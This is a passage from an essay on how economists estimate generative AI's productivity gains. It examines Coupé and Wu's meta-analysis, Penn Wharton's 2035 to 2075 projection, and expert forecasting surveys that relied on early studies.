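SE_i is the estimate's standard error, and b₀ is the gain that a perfectly precise study would be expected to find. The estimate of b₀ was 7.4%, and the studies' estimates rose by about 1.5 points for each extra point of standard error. Coupé and Wu then used the square of the standard error, as is usual when the simpler version shows an effect. That gave 16.7% again, which they kept as their preferred figure.

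The 17% therefore depends on which of two corrections is used. Coupé and Wu conclude that there is little evidence of serious publication bias, but the correction that gives 7.4% fits their data better by the same measure they used to choose among other models. With 7.4%, Acemoglu's formula gives a gain of about 0.2%. The average also depends on how the studies are weighted. It is 26.2% if every estimate counts equally and 1.5% if all the studies are assumed to measure the same effect, an assumption Coupé and Wu reject as unrealistic for such different kinds of work.

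The 17% also combines speed with quality, and cost savings depend mainly on speed. For measures of quantity, such as time spent or items produced, Coupé and Wu estimate a gain of 22.5%, closer to Acemoglu's figure. For quality, they estimate a gain of 8%, which is not statistically significant. The difference between the two estimates could be due to chance.

The meta-analysis can't show whether newer models help more, because Coupé and Wu did not include the model's version or release date in their comparisons. They compared experiments with other designs, software work with other work, ChatGPT with other tools, and quantity with quality. The papers they analyzed had all appeared by May 2025, so the average is an early estimate, as they acknowledge. Dating the model behind each of the 1,161 estimates would allow a direct test, although many papers would not give enough detail.

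### Penn Wharton's projection

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, used the same framework in its 2025 report *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*. It projected a gain in productivity and GDP of 1.5% by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075. The yearly boost peaks at about 0.2 percentage points in the early 2030s and then fades as fewer firms are left to adopt the tools.

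Penn Wharton Budget Model's exposure figure is 40%, twice Acemoglu's, although both come from the same ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. Acemoglu counted only tasks that AI could do at least 90% of, while Penn Wharton also counted those it could do between 50% and 90% of. According to Penn Wharton, Acemoglu read a score of 0.5 as meaning that AI could do exactly half of a task, when it stood for anything from 50% to 90%. This difference in interpretation doubles the forecast without any newer evidence on AI.

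The group kept the 23% profitable share and assumed a labour saving of 25%, based on seven studies. Five were published in 2023, including the support-agent study and Noy and Zhang's experiment. One of the two from 2025 is the paper on GitHub Copilot, whose experiments took place in 2022 and 2023. The publication dates therefore make the evidence look newer than it is. Some of the seven results, such as an 8% higher chance of being hired after getting algorithmic help with a CV, are not labour savings.

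Unlike Acemoglu, Penn Wharton allowed for better models by letting the saving grow from 25% to 40% over the coming decades, which means the time for a task falls from 75% of the original to 60%. If task time fell by 8% a year, as Merali estimated, this would take less than three years, though at the bottom of his interval it would take about 45. The projection also spreads adoption over many years. In the history it used as a guide, between 40% and 50% of workers were using a new technology ten years after its launch. The European Central Bank's survey found 52% of euro-area workers using AI at work in 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT came out. Occasional use of a chatbot is far from automating every task worth automating, but the early figures suggest a faster start than the historical pattern.

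The Penn Wharton Budget Model warns that the projection rests on limited data about AI's first effects and promises to update it. The warning is on the same page as the projection, but readers can easily miss it when someone quotes only the 1.5%.

### What forecasters rely on

Forecasts made with a formula rely on old studies, as their inputs show. Acemoglu and Penn Wharton both used the GPT-3 and ChatGPT results. Coupé and Wu point out that Briggs and Kodnani used estimates from studies of non-generative AI in their 2023 Goldman Sachs report, which predicted much larger effects on growth. Older evidence does not always lead to a low forecast, because forecasts also depend heavily on other assumptions.

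It is harder to tell what forecasts are based on when people make them by judgement. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). According to the former IBM executive Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2026), the survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 leading economists and 38 superforecasters.

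*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and GDP growth of 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically predicted 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Acemoglu's formula would add less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, and Penn Wharton's projection adds at most 0.2. If the half-point difference between the survey and the medium-run forecasts mostly reflects AI, the median economist expected far more from AI than either calculation implies, so economists were not simply repeating forecasts based on the early experiments. Respondents may also have had other reasons to be more optimistic than the government and private forecasters.

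The experts disagreed widely. Karger and colleagues found that their beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy explained more of this disagreement than their beliefs about how fast AI would improve. No field experiment has observed such systems at work across an economy, so economists must extrapolate. Some may start from the modest gains in published studies, others from earlier technologies such as electricity or the computer. Newer experiments would narrow the disagreement about economic effects only if forecasters agreed on how to extrapolate from a single task to a whole economy, and Acemoglu and Merali also disagree on this.

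An article that Wladawsky-Berger quotes reports that most economists still saw little evidence that AI was disrupting the job market but had begun to take seriously that it soon could. They seem to weigh past data against expectations about the technology, without treating the absence of an effect so far as proof that none will come. If that is typical, old labour-market data delay changes of opinion more than they prevent them.

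Forecasters have clearly underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and superforecasters through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

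This evidence concerns what the panel expected of the models, and it does not establish that outdated field studies caused the error. Benchmark scores usually appear within days or weeks of a model's release, so a panellist who follows them has nearly current information. A panellist who assumed that progress would slow down would make the same mistake. The panel also revisits questions as the evidence changes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, members again answered a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040, and forecast near-term progress on METR's time horizon.

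Forecasts of AI's effect on workers have also been too optimistic. Economists predicted that AI would cut developers' time by 39% in METR's first trial, but the developers took longer with AI. The prediction was close to the 40% reduction that Noy and Zhang found. There is no evidence that the economists had that study in mind, but if they did, an early experiment with an old model made them too optimistic about a newer one.
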